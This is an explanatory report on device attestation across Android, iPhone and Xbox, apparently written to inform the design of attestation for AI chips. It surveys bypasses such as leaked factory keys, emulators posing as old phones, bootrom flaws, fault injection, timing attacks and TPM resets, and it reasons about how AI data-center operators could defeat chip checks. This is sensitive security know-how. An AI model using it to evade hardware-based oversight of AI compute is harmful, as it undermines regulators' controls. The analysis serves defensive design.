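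The main risk is then a dishonest factory rather than a leaked key. An employee who could add public keys to the upload might register a piece of software as a real phone, and Google's server could not detect this. The design document, in OmniROM's *Remote Provisioning HAL*, describes two partial safeguards. Manufacturers that sign their phones' public keys themselves, rather than upload them, must first pass a security audit of their factory. In the final phase of the rollout, the company that makes the phone's main chip also records or certifies the public key, so a false entry would need the cooperation of both companies.

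An earlier phase ties the phone's permanent key to its start-up process. At each step, a certificate describes the code that the phone loaded, and it can include a version number. Google issues regular certificates only if every step ran with debugging off and with protection against reverting to older software. Google can therefore reject outdated or test-mode firmware before an app asks for an attestation. This partly addresses the complaint by Shakevsky and colleagues that servers couldn't check which version of Samsung's protected software was running.

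Remote provisioning also makes the phone dependent on Google. A phone that stays offline for longer than its certificates last can't produce a valid attestation until it reconnects. If Google stopped issuing certificates to a manufacturer, all of that manufacturer's phones would lose attestation within about two months. Under the old scheme, a phone could keep signing for years without contacting a server.

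### Which phones still have factory keys

Google introduced remote provisioning as an option in Android 12, and in 2022 Bires said that Android 13 would require it. The requirement came later than that, and Google's documentation is inconsistent about when. The Android Open Source Project says that Android 15 requires all devices to implement remote provisioning, while Google's guide for app developers describes it as optional under Android 15. According to the guide, phones that launch with Android 16 use only remote provisioning, so they have no factory key to leak.

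In February 2026 Google began issuing remotely provisioned phones certificates that lead to a new root certificate, and it scheduled these phones to use only the new root from April 10. Phones with factory keys can't switch from the old root, so servers must trust both. *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)*, a post by a mobile security vendor, warns that a server with only the old root now rejects most modern phones, even though nothing is wrong with them.

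As a side effect of the change, verifiers have since April been able to tell from the root of a phone's certificate chain whether the phone uses a factory key. A bank could, for example, accept older phones for checking a balance but require the new root for large transfers.

According to A-SIT Plus, many manufacturers encrypted their phones' factory keys properly, so a file copied from one of those phones is useless elsewhere. But a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the manufacturer did this, and a thief will use a key from one that didn't. He can present that key even if his own phone is new, provided the server still accepts old phones, so any service that wants to keep customers with older phones stays exposed to leaked factory keys. The certificate that Google publishes for the old root is valid until March 2042.

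Newer phones can still give false reports without anyone stealing a key. Guardsquare describes flaws in some phones' start-up code that let a modified phone report itself as unmodified, and several of the affected models use remote provisioning. The protected hardware in these phones keeps its key secret but signs a false statement with it.

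## Checking that a phone is unmodified

A phone whose unique key has never been stolen can still run an operating system that its owner has altered, so a server has to check the software as well. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) notes that Android manufacturers often let owners unlock the bootloader, which allows the phone to run software that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Rooting such a phone is permitted, and a bank's server only needs to detect it. Apple doesn't let owners unlock the bootloader, so anyone who wants full control of an iPhone has to find a security flaw.

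### SafetyNet and the phones without secure hardware

Google introduced SafetyNet Attestation in 2017 to tell app developers whether a phone was genuine and unrooted. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes how it worked. A Google component on the phone, separate from the app, examined the device and sent its findings to Google. Google's servers returned a signed result, which the developer's server could check. Google was the verifier, and the app developer, such as a bank or game company, was the relying party.

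The findings came from software on the phone being checked, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could interfere with them. On Android 4 and 5 the service could not read the start-up state, so it missed unlocked bootloaders. Mulliner and Kozyrakis (*Inside Android's SafetyNet Attestation*, 2017) concluded that an attacker in a laboratory could almost always get around the check. They expected this to be harder on an up-to-date phone, and on one that also had to work normally from day to day. The need for normal daily use hinders an owner who wants to root his phone and keep his banking app, but it hardly affects a fraudster who uses devices only to open accounts.

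In the spring of 2020, Google began using hardware attestations, which a rooted operating system can't rewrite, in SafetyNet on some phones. Android Police (2020) reported that the developer of a popular rooting tool doubted he could keep hiding the tool once Google fully applied the change, which Google did five years later.

Google could not demand hardware evidence from every phone because many couldn't produce it. Its rules for manufacturers, in *9.10. Device Integrity*, allow an exemption for devices that launched without Verified Boot and can't add it through an update. SafetyNet's servers therefore kept accepting software evidence, according to XDA Developers' *SafetyNet’s hardware attestation feature is here to stay*. When hardware evidence was missing, the device might be an unmodified old phone, or it might be a rooted new phone or an emulator made to look like an old one. Anyone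 could claim that a device lacked secure hardware, because that claim can't carry a hardware signature.

Google let developers see whether a SafetyNet result relied on hardware evidence, and developers could require it. XDA Developers noted that Google had also begun to prefer hardware evidence in many cases where an app had not asked for it. The site still expected attackers to keep bypassing the check until Google stopped accepting software evidence entirely.

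A made-up example shows why the preference didn't help much. Suppose a fraudster wants 1,000 fake customers. To pass the hardware check, he has to buy 1,000 genuine phones at $200 each, or $200,000. To pass the software check, he spends $5,000 once on an emulator that imitates an old phone, and each copy costs almost nothing, so he chooses the emulator. If Google improved the hardware check until it cost him $2,000 a phone, he would still pay $5,000 for the emulator. In the terms of the earlier formula, an attacker who can choose between paths pays the lowest F + nv, so a check with an optional weaker path is only as strong as that path.

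### Three verdicts in Play Integrity

Google launched a successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and announced SafetyNet's retirement that June. It first planned to phase out SafetyNet by 2024 but postponed the final date to January 31, 2025, when all calls to it stopped working. Google's *[Reminder] SafetyNet Attestation API support ending* (2024) gave that deadline and ruled out extensions.

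Play Integrity also reports whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes. In its older mode, the phone performs a fresh check for each request and includes a challenge from the developer's server. A newer mode, which Google added in July 2023, stores some of the evidence on the phone so that it can answer faster. MacDonald and Herwig point out that the fresh check can shorten the time between examining the phone and acting on the result.

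The service grades a phone with up to three verdicts, called basic, device and strong. A phone receives every verdict whose conditions it meets. Google's *Integrity verdicts* gives different conditions for older and newer versions of Android:

| Verdict | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An attestation whose certificate chain leads to Google. The bootloader may be unlocked and the system altered. | Basic checks of the system, which need not rest on hardware evidence |
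| Device | Hardware proof that the bootloader is locked and the system is a certified manufacturer's version | A genuine, certified device, with hardware evidence used only in part |
| Strong | The device verdict, plus security updates within the last year for every part of the system | Hardware proof that the phone started correctly, with no need for recent updates |

Google's emulator for playing Android games on a PC receives a separate "virtual" verdict. Any other emulator should receive no verdict unless it passes as a phone.

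The column for Android 13 and later shows rules that Google announced in December 2024 in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024). Developers could adopt the new rules immediately, and Google moved everyone else to them in May 2025. Elliott also said Google would collect about 90 percent fewer signals from each device, since a signed hardware report replaces much of the indirect evidence.

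Accounts differ on how much the older verdicts relied on hardware. Android Authority's *Google Play’s latest security change may break many Android apps* (2025) reported that only the strong verdict had used hardware evidence. Google says the device verdict already used it on phones with Android 13 or later. Both could be right if Google used hardware evidence when a phone supplied it and accepted weaker evidence when the phone did not.

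### What the 2025 change closed

Google could require hardware evidence on Android 13 and later because nearly every unmodified phone running that software could supply it. A rooted phone that reported running Android 13 without secure hardware was no longer likely to get even the basic verdict. The same was true of emulators, which have no protected hardware of their own.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that the change would cut device and basic verdicts by about 0.4 percent each. Strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5 percent because of the new rule on updates. Google also expected 2.5 percent fewer confirmations that a user had obtained the app from Google Play, and 7 percent fewer responses with optional signals, because both now require Google Play to have installed or updated the app. These are averages across apps, and Google did not estimate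 how many of the lost verdicts had gone to attackers. The 0.4 percent figure suggests that closing the fallback affected few honest owners of newer phones. Most of the people affected had phones whose manufacturers had stopped sending updates.

The old rules continued to apply to phones with Android 12 or earlier. Google suggests that developers read the phone's Android version from the response and set their requirements accordingly, but says the version is most reliable on Android 13 and later, where hardware backs it. A server that sets looser requirements for old phones therefore relies on the version where the evidence for it is weakest. The server could instead require the strong verdict, which needs hardware proof, but it would then turn away any old phones that can't provide that proof.

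Google also kept a smaller fallback that lets it issue a temporary device verdict from other signals when hardware evidence is unavailable. Google decides when to use the fallback, so a phone can't trigger it just by reporting that it has no hardware evidence, but an attacker who found another way to trigger it would regain part of the old bypass.

On newer phones, attackers now needed a signature from a key that Google trusts. Android Authority predicted that owners of rooted phones would soon have to use leaked keys or restore their original software. Google was better off even when attackers succeeded, because it can revoke a leaked key once it notices the leak, while the software fallback had given it nothing to revoke.

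There is little public evidence of how much abuse the check prevents. Google says that apps using Play Integrity features see 80 percent less unauthorized use on average than other apps. But MacDonald and Herwig found the check more often in apps with many downloads, whose owners may also invest more in other defenses, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the check.

### Who the stricter check turns away

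Google's device verdict requires a system that Google has certified, so it can reject secure systems that Google hasn't certified. GrapheneOS, the maker of an alternative Android system, objects that its users fail the check even though their phones can prove which system they started with. It recommends that apps read the hardware attestation directly and keep their own list of acceptable systems. GrapheneOS has an interest in this change, but its technical point is sound, because Android's attestation identifies the key that signed the operating system. A bank could therefore accept GrapheneOS and still refuse a rooted phone, but it would have to judge each system itself, which most banks currently leave to Google.

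The social network X chose a strict sign-in check. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in May that it was shutting out people with alternative Android systems, along with the owner of an old Galaxy S9+ who was using the official app. Ingress, an outdoor phone game, chose a looser check. It announced in *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings* that from February 24, 2025 it would adopt the new service but check only for the basic verdict and the phone's Android version. A rooted phone can pass this check, but an ordinary emulator on a newer version of Android can't, which is useful to Ingress because bots are among its stated concerns.

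Ingress also accepted weaker evidence, but its server could identify what that evidence showed, unlike a server with a silent fallback. Accepting weaker evidence does limited damage if the server labels it and gives those devices less access, as when streaming services send lower-quality video to weaker devices. If a bank similarly limited what old phones could do, a fraudster would gain little by using an emulator to imitate one.

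AI chips that are too old to attest would raise the same problem. If a regulator accepted an operator's written declaration for those chips, the operator could falsely declare newer chips as old ones. But there are far fewer AI chips than phones, so a regulator could list the exempt chips by serial number and then close the list, whereas Google has no complete list of genuine old phones to check against. The number of exempt chips would then fall as they wore out.

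### The iPhone and its start-up code

Apple keeps an iPhone's most sensitive keys in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside the main chip. Apps can ask the Secure Enclave to sign something, but iOS can't read the keys, so a jailbreak that takes over iOS doesn't expose them by itself. However, the attacker then controls the software that passes requests to the Secure Enclave, which might use a genuine key to sign a request that the unmodified app would never have made.

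In September 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the code that runs first when an iPhone starts. Apple could not patch the flaw because this code is in read-only memory. The flaw affected Apple's mobile devices released between 2011 and 2017, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, and MacRumors (2019) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. It was the first public flaw of this kind since 2010.

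Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* explains that an attacker still had to have the phone in hand and repeat the attack each time the phone started. According to iClarified, owners of the newest affected models also have to do without their passcode and Face ID, both of which depend on the Secure Enclave. The flaw was useful to hobbyists and to anyone examining a seized phone, but criminals couldn't use it to attack large numbers of phones over the internet.

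iOS 17 does not run on the iPhone X or older models, according to Corellium's *iOS/iPadOS 26 and the “Trust, but Can’t Verify” Crisis*, so an app that requires iOS 17 excludes every iPhone with the 2019 flaw. In June 2026, however, researchers disclosed a start-up flaw in the next two generations of chips, one of which powers the iPhone 11, a phone that can run iOS 26. So far there is only a proof of concept for exploiting the new flaw, and nobody has released a jailbreak based on the flaw alone.

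### Public jailbreaks in 2026

Shortly before iOS 26 came out in 2025, iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* reported that no public jailbreak existed for anything newer than iOS 16. The first one for iOS 26 appeared on August 7, 2026, 326 days after the system's release. Among iPhones, it works only on the iPhone 11 range and the second-generation iPhone SE, and only on the first two releases of iOS 26. The chip in these phones also has the new start-up flaw, but the jailbreak uses different flaws. Apple no longer approves installations of those two releases, so a phone updated past them can't go back. iClarified lists no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16 or 17. According to Clubic's *La renaissance du jailbreak* (2026), the last jailbreak that worked on the newest iPhones of its time came out in 2020.

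This long gap is due partly to Apple's defenses and partly to falling demand. iDownloadBlog describes a jailbreaking community that lost interest as the wait grew. Clubic adds that European law has required Apple to allow rival app stores since March 2024, which removed the most common reason for jailbreaking in Europe.

Professionals with a different motive did much better. In October 2026 Calif, a security company, jailbroke an iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris, and the jailbreak survived a restart. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) reports that it defeated a hardware defense against memory attacks that Apple had introduced a year earlier. A week later Calif jailbroke the iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale, using an attack sent through messaging apps. Apple's next update, on October 26, fixed most of the flaws Calif had used. Calif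 has not published the technical details and does not plan to release a public tool, according to *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026).

A list of public jailbreaks would therefore make the newest iPhones look unbroken. Some attackers also don't want to publish their methods. In September 2026 Apple patched a different flaw that it said someone may have used against specific individuals. Older iPhones that can't run iOS 26 got the same fix four weeks later.

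Calif says it used AI in its work on iOS but gives no details. It said earlier that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped it attack the same kind of memory defense on a Mac in under a week. If AI tools make such flaws cheaper to find, F will fall for attackers as well as for researchers who report the flaws.

### The two platforms on the five measures

| Measure | Android's check | iPhone |
|---|---|---|
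| Time to the first public break | Researchers described bypasses in SafetyNet's first year. Leaked keys were already available when hardware evidence became compulsory. | The 2019 flaw became public about eight years after the iPhone 4S went on sale and two years after the iPhone X. iOS 26 lasted 326 days, and the iPhone Duo fell on its first day. |
| Physical work on each device | None for an emulator | The 2019 flaw needs it at every start. The attack on the iPhone Duo needed none. |
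| Can the maker patch it? | Google can change its servers' rules without updating phones, but it made hardware evidence compulsory only in 2025. | Apple can't change read-only start-up code. It fixed most of Calif's flaws within ten days of the first demonstration. |
| Can the verifier revoke? | The fallback involved no key to revoke. Google can revoke leaked keys. | A server can turn away old models, provided it has sound evidence of the model. |
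| Share of devices reached | Any device that could pass for an old phone | The 2019 flaw reached every model with the affected chips. The first iOS 26 jailbreak reached a few models on two releases. |

SafetyNet's fallback was a class break with v close to zero, because the attacker needed only software. The 2019 iPhone flaw also affected a whole class of devices, but exploiting it took some work on each phone. That work protected ordinary owners, because their phones are spread among millions of people and restart from time to time.

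The operator of an AI data center could exploit a similar flaw much more easily. The chips are all in one building, the operator's staff have physical access to every one of them, and servers may run for weeks without restarting. If the attack took ten minutes per chip and had to be repeated at each start, attacking 10,000 chips once would take about 1,700 hours of labor, or about ten months for one technician. At $50 an hour, that is about $8.30 a chip. Read-only start-up code therefore needs more scrutiny in an AI chip than in a phone, and needs it before manufacture.

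## Checking that a game console is unmodified

A phone's maker and its owner usually both want the phone to be secure, because the owner also loses if a thief gets into his banking app. A console maker has to protect the console from its owner, who can open it and spend unlimited time attacking it. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards, that makers sell consoles below cost and recover the loss through game royalties. An owner who plays copied games therefore leaves the maker with a loss, and one who cheats online drives away paying players. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a report on a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, compares the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory that must still open easily for anyone with the right key.

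According to Prado's *Breaking the console*, the Atari 2600 of 1977 could not check whether a cartridge was legitimate and ran any that fitted. Later consoles use secure boot, and an online service can check them again when they connect. As on phones, an attacker who controls the start-up code can make the online check unreliable.

### The original Xbox: a shared secret on the circuit board

Microsoft kept the first piece of the Xbox's start-up code in a chip beside the processor, together with the key that decrypted the next piece. Putting them inside the processor would have required a more expensive custom part. The code and the key therefore crossed the circuit board unencrypted each time the console started. Microsoft assumed that amateurs could not record such a fast signal and that nobody with professional equipment would want to. Attackers did record it, and because every console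 used the same key, one recording revealed the key for all of them. The hardware researcher Andrew Huang published a study of the console's secrets in May 2002, before Microsoft launched its online service.

The key let attackers read the next piece of code, and a second mistake let them change it. Microsoft's engineers had only 512 bytes for the first piece, so they planned a short check. They intended to use a cipher in which any change to the code would scramble everything after it, so the console would only need to check the last few characters. Late in the design, Microsoft switched to a cipher without this property but kept the check, so attackers could change earlier code and still pass it. They built small add-on chips, called modchips, that replaced the start-up code. Installing one took little expertise, and some needed no soldering.

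Microsoft responded by changing both the key and the check. The new key crossed the same board, so attackers could record it in the same way. The new check computed a fingerprint of the code, but changing certain pairs of bits together left the fingerprint the same, much as the digits of 35 and 44 both add up to 8.

Some hackers feared that using Microsoft's key would break US copyright law, so they looked for flaws that didn't require it and found three more. The processor kept running in a situation where Microsoft's engineers had expected it to stop. The engineers had blocked a list of dangerous commands but missed some. They had also forgotten an old processor feature that could redirect the start-up. Each flaw gave control of the console to anyone who could alter its board or its stored code.

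### The Xbox 360: one repair after another

Microsoft put the Xbox 360's first start-up code inside a custom processor, where nobody could record or alter it by tapping the circuit board. Each console's processor also held a unique key. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system, allowed only signed software to run. Permanent fuses in the processor recorded which updates the console had received, so an owner could not return to an older version with a known flaw.

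Attackers found a flaw in the hypervisor and first exploited it with a modified saved game. They later developed a hardware method because reloading the game each time was inconvenient. According to course slides from the University of Arizona, consoles received Microsoft's fixes when they connected to Xbox Live, and new consoles came with the latest updates. Owners could keep the flaw by staying offline, but those who had already updated had to get past the fuses.

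To do that, he needed a check value that depended on his console's secret key. The console compared his guess with the correct value one byte at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a guess took slightly longer to fail when more of its first bytes were right. If the value is 16 bytes long and each byte has 256 possibilities, guessing the whole value at once could take 256^16 attempts, a 39-digit number. An attacker who can confirm each byte separately needs at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, attempts. Harrison and colleagues report that this attack could succeed within a day.

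Another attack used fault injection, briefly disturbing a chip's electrical signals so that the chip carries out a step incorrectly. A well-timed disturbance made the Xbox 360 accept altered start-up code as genuine. Microsoft added random delays and repeated the check, but attackers found a way to return consoles to the older code. Microsoft then removed the connections that attackers were using to time the disturbance, but they found the same signals at the processor. The attacks stopped only with the last version of the hardware.

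The disc drive took even longer to secure. The processor could check the signature on a game's data, but it could not distinguish an original disc from a copy, so it relied on the drive for that. Microsoft bought drives from several suppliers, and attackers broke seven versions of them. One drive stored its key unencrypted, and several had a factory mode that let outsiders read the key or replace the drive's software. Microsoft later disabled rewriting with a permanent connection inside the drive chip's package. Attackers cut the connection, and kits went on sale to help inexperienced owners do the same. The next version resisted direct attack, but an attacker who had already broken the processor could read the drive's key from it. Microsoft finally succeeded by combining a secure drive with a processor that resisted fault injection.

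A verifier that trusts a processor's report also has to trust the parts the processor relies on. For example, if an AI chip reported how many other chips it was connected to, the report would be only as reliable as the chip's method of identifying them.

### Which attacks a better design would have stopped

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks, some real and some only proposed, in a survey they presented in shorter form at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They note that the features on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, which makes tampering with a board far cheaper. A designer should therefore keep secrets inside the chip, encrypt and check any data that leaves it, and verify the signature on all stored code, so that an attacker has to tamper with the chip itself.

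Their summary table groups the attacks into 39 entries and classifies each by the failure that made it possible. By that classification, sound design or careful implementation would have prevented 29 of them. Such defenses cannot stop another seven, which include hidden radio beacons and devices that destroy a board with high voltage. Two are mixed cases. The remaining entry is Bloomberg's 2018 report of spy chips in servers, which gave too little technical detail to judge.

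All ten entries for the Xbox and Xbox 360 are among the 29. A good design alone would not have been enough, because the survey attributes six of the ten to implementation mistakes and a seventh partly to them. Most of the other systems in the survey had little or no protection against someone opening them, and Microsoft's consoles were almost the only ones whose makers had tried to provide it and failed. Preventable flaws are easier to recognize afterwards than to avoid, and Microsoft needed two generations of consoles and many hardware revisions even with its own revenue at stake.

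The survey also describes attacks on attestation itself. In many personal computers, the Trusted Platform Module is a separate chip on the board that records and signs measurements of the start-up code. Researchers showed that someone with access to the board could restart this module without restarting the processor, and then feed it measurements of approved software that had never run. The module would sign these false measurements, and the verifier would receive a report with a valid signature. This is possible because the module doesn't check which device is sending it measurements. The industry group behind the module said that its original standard was not meant to withstand tampering with the board. CNAS cited the use of these modules against cheating as a precedent for AI chips.

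### What Microsoft built into the Xbox One

In the 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that nobody had done this to the Xbox One in its almost six years on the market. Trent (2019), in *The Power of Physical Access*, argued that protections against modification always fail against someone who holds the device. Trent's example was the Nintendo Switch, on which hobbyists had gained "devastating capabilities" less than two years after its launch.

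Microsoft wanted breaking into the console to cost more than it was worth, rather than to be impossible. According to Harrison and colleagues, Chen treated "every exposed pin" on the board as a point of attack but did not worry about tampering inside the chip, because that costs more than several video games. Slides from a 2002 cryptography workshop, published by IACR (2002), the cryptographers' association, list $1,000 in games or $200 in game services over the original Xbox's lifetime. In the earlier formula, Microsoft aimed to keep v above V, which was about $1,000 for a pirate who copied all those games.

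The Xbox One had several layers of defense:

- Microsoft and the chip maker AMD designed a custom chip and distrusted everything outside it. The chip assumed that an attacker could have altered any data from the flash memory, the hard drive or even the main memory.
- A security processor inside the chip handled all the console's secrets and never let the main processor read them. On the Xbox 360, an attacker who controlled the main processor could read important keys.
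- The hypervisor kept games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate compartments and encrypted each one's memory with a different key. A flaw in one game therefore did not expose the rest of the system.
- Microsoft tied the encryption keys to software versions. As RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, explains, breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next.
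- The disc drive had proper secure boot of its own.

These layers left one critical piece of code that Microsoft could not replace, the security processor's start-up code, which is permanently stored in the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 19 kilobytes, small enough for engineers to review closely. The security processor checked two signatures on the code it loaded next and paused for random intervals to make fault injection harder to time. It had no working debugging connections that an attacker could use to watch it run.

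### The attack shown in 2026

The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke this start-up code and presented his method at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse in 2026, more than twelve years after the console's launch. He used fault injection, which forces correctly written code to run incorrectly, twice in a single start. The first fault switched off a protection that separates parts of the security processor's memory, and the second made the processor run code he had supplied. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the kind of programming mistake that exposed the original Xbox.

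Each fault succeeded about once in a hundred attempts, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took between a hundred thousand and several million restarts. If a restart took five seconds, an illustrative figure, 10,000 attempts would take about 14 hours and a million would take about 58 days. A machine can do this unattended, so most of the human effort goes into developing the method and preparing each console.

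*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that calls the hack a complete compromise. It lets an attacker run unsigned software at every level and decrypt games and firmware, and Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update. But Pure Xbox (2026) says that the attack requires several hardware modifications, that ordinary owners are unlikely to try it, and that it works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or X. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, reported earlier that the Xbox One X had protection against fault injection.

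The attack made two statements by Harrison and colleagues outdated. They had written that the latest consoles had no known weaknesses to tampering, and that random delays and the removal of timing signals made a stable fault attack "near impossible". The Xbox One had both defenses, but Gaasedelen worked out the timing from indirect signs such as the chip's power consumption. Still, the attack is hardly stable, since it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The defenses made it much more laborious but did not prevent it.

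As with the 2019 iPhone flaw, an attacker has to work on each device by hand, which protects Microsoft from mass piracy as long as there is no other method. But a difficult physical attack on one console can expose software bugs that make many consoles easier to attack. The Arizona slides mention using a fault attack on the Xbox 360 to read out the hypervisor and look for such bugs, and the decrypted Xbox One firmware could serve the same purpose. Microsoft could not stop attackers from searching for bugs, though it could patch any it learned about.

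### Strong design or little reason to attack

The Xbox One may have resisted hacking for so long only because few capable people attacked it, as with the early smartcards. Microsoft gave hobbyists less reason to try by adding a developer mode, in which owners could run their own programs. Course slides from the University of Waterloo describe the mode as a possible compromise to delay hacking. Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News argued that it removed a major incentive to hack the console, since owners could officially install emulators of older consoles. One recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate deterrent.

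Forum recollections are weak evidence, but the history of the earlier consoles supports the idea. xboxdevwiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* notes that the original Xbox used a single system to keep out Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. A hobbyist who wanted to run Linux had to defeat the same system as a pirate, and pirates could use what the hobbyist found. Hobbyists also contributed to the Xbox 360's security problems, because the people who developed the hardware method of exploiting its hypervisor flaw wanted a more convenient way to run homemade software.

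Developer mode did not help pirates, though, and pirates could be persistent. Attackers defeated seven versions of the Xbox 360's disc drive, although breaking it only let people play copied games, not run homemade software. Pirates had the same motive to attack the Xbox One's drive, but Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful attack on it. This suggests that Microsoft had learned to build a better drive, although piracy may also have become less attractive because many Xbox One games were available on PCs.

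The final version of the Xbox 360 had no known physical weakness and no developer mode, but this is limited evidence that its design was good. Anyone who wanted a modified Xbox 360 could buy an older one, so attackers had little reason to keep working on the last version.

The figures from Gaasedelen's attack are better evidence than the number of years before anyone published a break, because they measure the difficulty directly. Lack of interest may explain the delay, but not why the attack needed two separate faults and succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts. Microsoft's design probably explains why each console is so hard to attack, and developer mode probably accounts for some of the delay.

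As the earlier table showed, a cost that deters console pirates would not deter someone attacking AI chips. Even if preparing each device cost $500, another invented figure, that would be less than 2 percent of the $30,000 that an AI chip was worth to the attacker. Microsoft could ignore tampering inside the console's chip because such tampering costs more than several games, but an AI chip's designer can't assume that it costs more than the chip is worth.

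The idea behind developer mode may carry over to AI chips more easily. If a rule restricted only the largest training runs, most chip owners would gain nothing by breaking its enforcement mechanism. But if the mechanism also prevented owners from repairing chips, reselling them or running their own firmware, hobbyists and independent repairers would have a reason to look for flaws, and smugglers could use whatever they published.

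## Tying the attested device to a user account

Account binding depends on a record that connects a device with an account. Apple, Google and the console makers use different kinds of record:

| | What the server stores | What it learns when the device returns |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Attest | A public key for each device, filed with the account, and a count of the signatures so far | The request comes from the same installation of the genuine app |
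| Google's Play Integrity | Up to three yes-or-no flags per device, which Google keeps for the developer | Whether the phone and app are genuine, whether the user got the app from Google Play, and whether the developer has flagged the phone before |
| Game console | The maker's list of barred consoles and barred accounts | Which console is connecting and which account is signed in |

### App Attest: a key for each installation

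When a customer installs her bank's app on an iPhone, enrollment works much as it does on Android. The bank's server sends a challenge, and the phone's Secure Enclave creates a new pair of keys. Apple certifies each public key once, and the certificate includes a fingerprint computed partly from the challenge. The bank's server checks the attestation and stores the public key with the customer's account, along with a receipt that it can later exchange for Apple's estimate of how many keys the phone has created.

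The server makes several checks along the way, each of which stops a different attack:

| Check | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint matches the server's challenge | Resend an attestation that an honest phone produced earlier |
| The attestation names the bank's app | Write an app of his own, get a key certified for it and present that key to the bank |
| The key comes from Apple's live service, not its test service | Enroll with a test copy of the app, which may lack the protections of the released one |
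| The key's counter is at zero | Enroll a key that has already signed other requests |
| No other account has the key | Use one attestation to enroll several accounts |

When the customer later sends $50 to her sister, the app combines the payment details with a new challenge, and the phone signs them together with the counter, which is now at, say, 41. An attacker who changes $50 to $5,000 invalidates the signature. Resending a copy of the request also fails, because the server has recorded 41 and accepts only a higher number. Apple expects developers to ask for these signatures mainly when a request reaches sensitive or paid content.

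Apple certifies the key but doesn't connect it to anyone's account. Developers do that in their own databases, though some may not need to. Firefox for iPhone, whose code Mozilla publishes, uses App Attest to control access to a proxy server for language models. According to the code, the server stores each public key under the key's own identifier, which is enough to recognize a returning installation whether or not the server knows who is using it.

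The private key can't move to a new phone. According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, keys are also lost when a user reinstalls the app, restores the phone from a backup or passes it to someone else. Apple designed them this way for privacy. In each case the app has to create a new key, and the new attestation doesn't identify the old one.

This makes the scheme weakest when a customer changes phones. A customer with a new iPhone and a thief with her password and his own iPhone both present a known account and an unknown key from a genuine device. The bank can't distinguish them by the attestation, so it has to rely on something else, such as approval from the old phone or a visit to a branch. If it accepts a code sent by email, anyone who can read the customer's email can enroll a phone. Apple's 2026 developer session lists new keys for existing users among the common pitfalls and advises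 developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone.

In the same session, Apple announced that App Attest works on Macs starting with macOS 27. A Mac's owner can switch off protections that an iPhone's owner can't, so the certificate for a Mac's key also includes the conditions under which the Mac may use the key. Apple tells developers to have their servers trust the key only if those conditions include the strictest start-up setting and System Integrity Protection, which stops even an administrator from altering core system files. Only one value is acceptable, so the server only has to check for that value.

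Apple has also added the app's version number to its attestations and signed requests, along with how that copy of the app reached the device, for example through the App Store, Apple's testing service or a developer's own computer. A bank could use these signals to refuse test copies or any version with a known flaw. Apple also advises developers to be suspicious when a device unexpectedly reports that it doesn't support App Attest. Emulators got past SafetyNet similarly, by posing as phones too old to have secure hardware.

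### Play Integrity: a verdict for each action

Play Integrity produces a signed verdict for each check, which the developer's server can tie to one action, rather than a lasting key for the developer to store. Suppose a customer asks her bank to send $500 to her landlord. In the newer of the service's two modes, the app computes a fingerprint of those details, called a request hash, and includes it in the check. Google returns the hash inside the verdict. The bank's server computes the same fingerprint from the request it received and refuses the payment if the two differ. This prevents an attacker from attaching a verdict obtained for viewing a balance to a transfer.

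The older mode uses a challenge from the developer's server, and the developer must also reject any verdict that arrives twice. In the newer mode, Google Play handles repeated verdicts. Google had reason to take over some of this work because, according to MacDonald and Herwig, some SafetyNet apps created or checked the challenge on the phone itself, where an attacker could interfere with it.

A separate licensing verdict shows whether the user installed or paid for the app through Google Play, according to Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*. This is unrelated to the user's bank account, so a thief who installs the bank's app from Google Play and signs in with a stolen password is still licensed. The verdict is more useful to the seller of a paid game who wants to refuse pirated copies, because a copy from outside Google Play comes back as unlicensed.

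Google also offers two pieces of information about a device's past. An activity level shows whether the device has recently requested an unusually large number of verdicts, which may mean a program is operating it. Device recall, still in beta, lets a developer recognize a phone that misbehaved under an earlier account.

Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a feature in which Google stores three yes-or-no values per device for each developer, who decides what they mean. The values remain after the phone is reset or the app is reinstalled. A developer can use them as three separate flags, for example to mark a phone that has already had a free trial, or combine them to give the phone one of eight labels. Google records the month and year of each change. All of a developer's apps share the same three values.

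A developer can set a value only within 14 days of checking the phone, and fraud often takes longer than that to surface. Suppose a fraudster opens an account on March 1, last uses the app on March 3, and the bank discovers the fraud on March 20. The bank's chance to flag his phone ended on March 17. If he comes back in April under another name, the phone carries no flag. The bank can avoid this by recording a value when a customer enrolls, before it knows whether the customer is honest. With eight possible values, it could count from zero to seven, adding one each time someone opens an account on the phone, and look more closely once the count reaches four.

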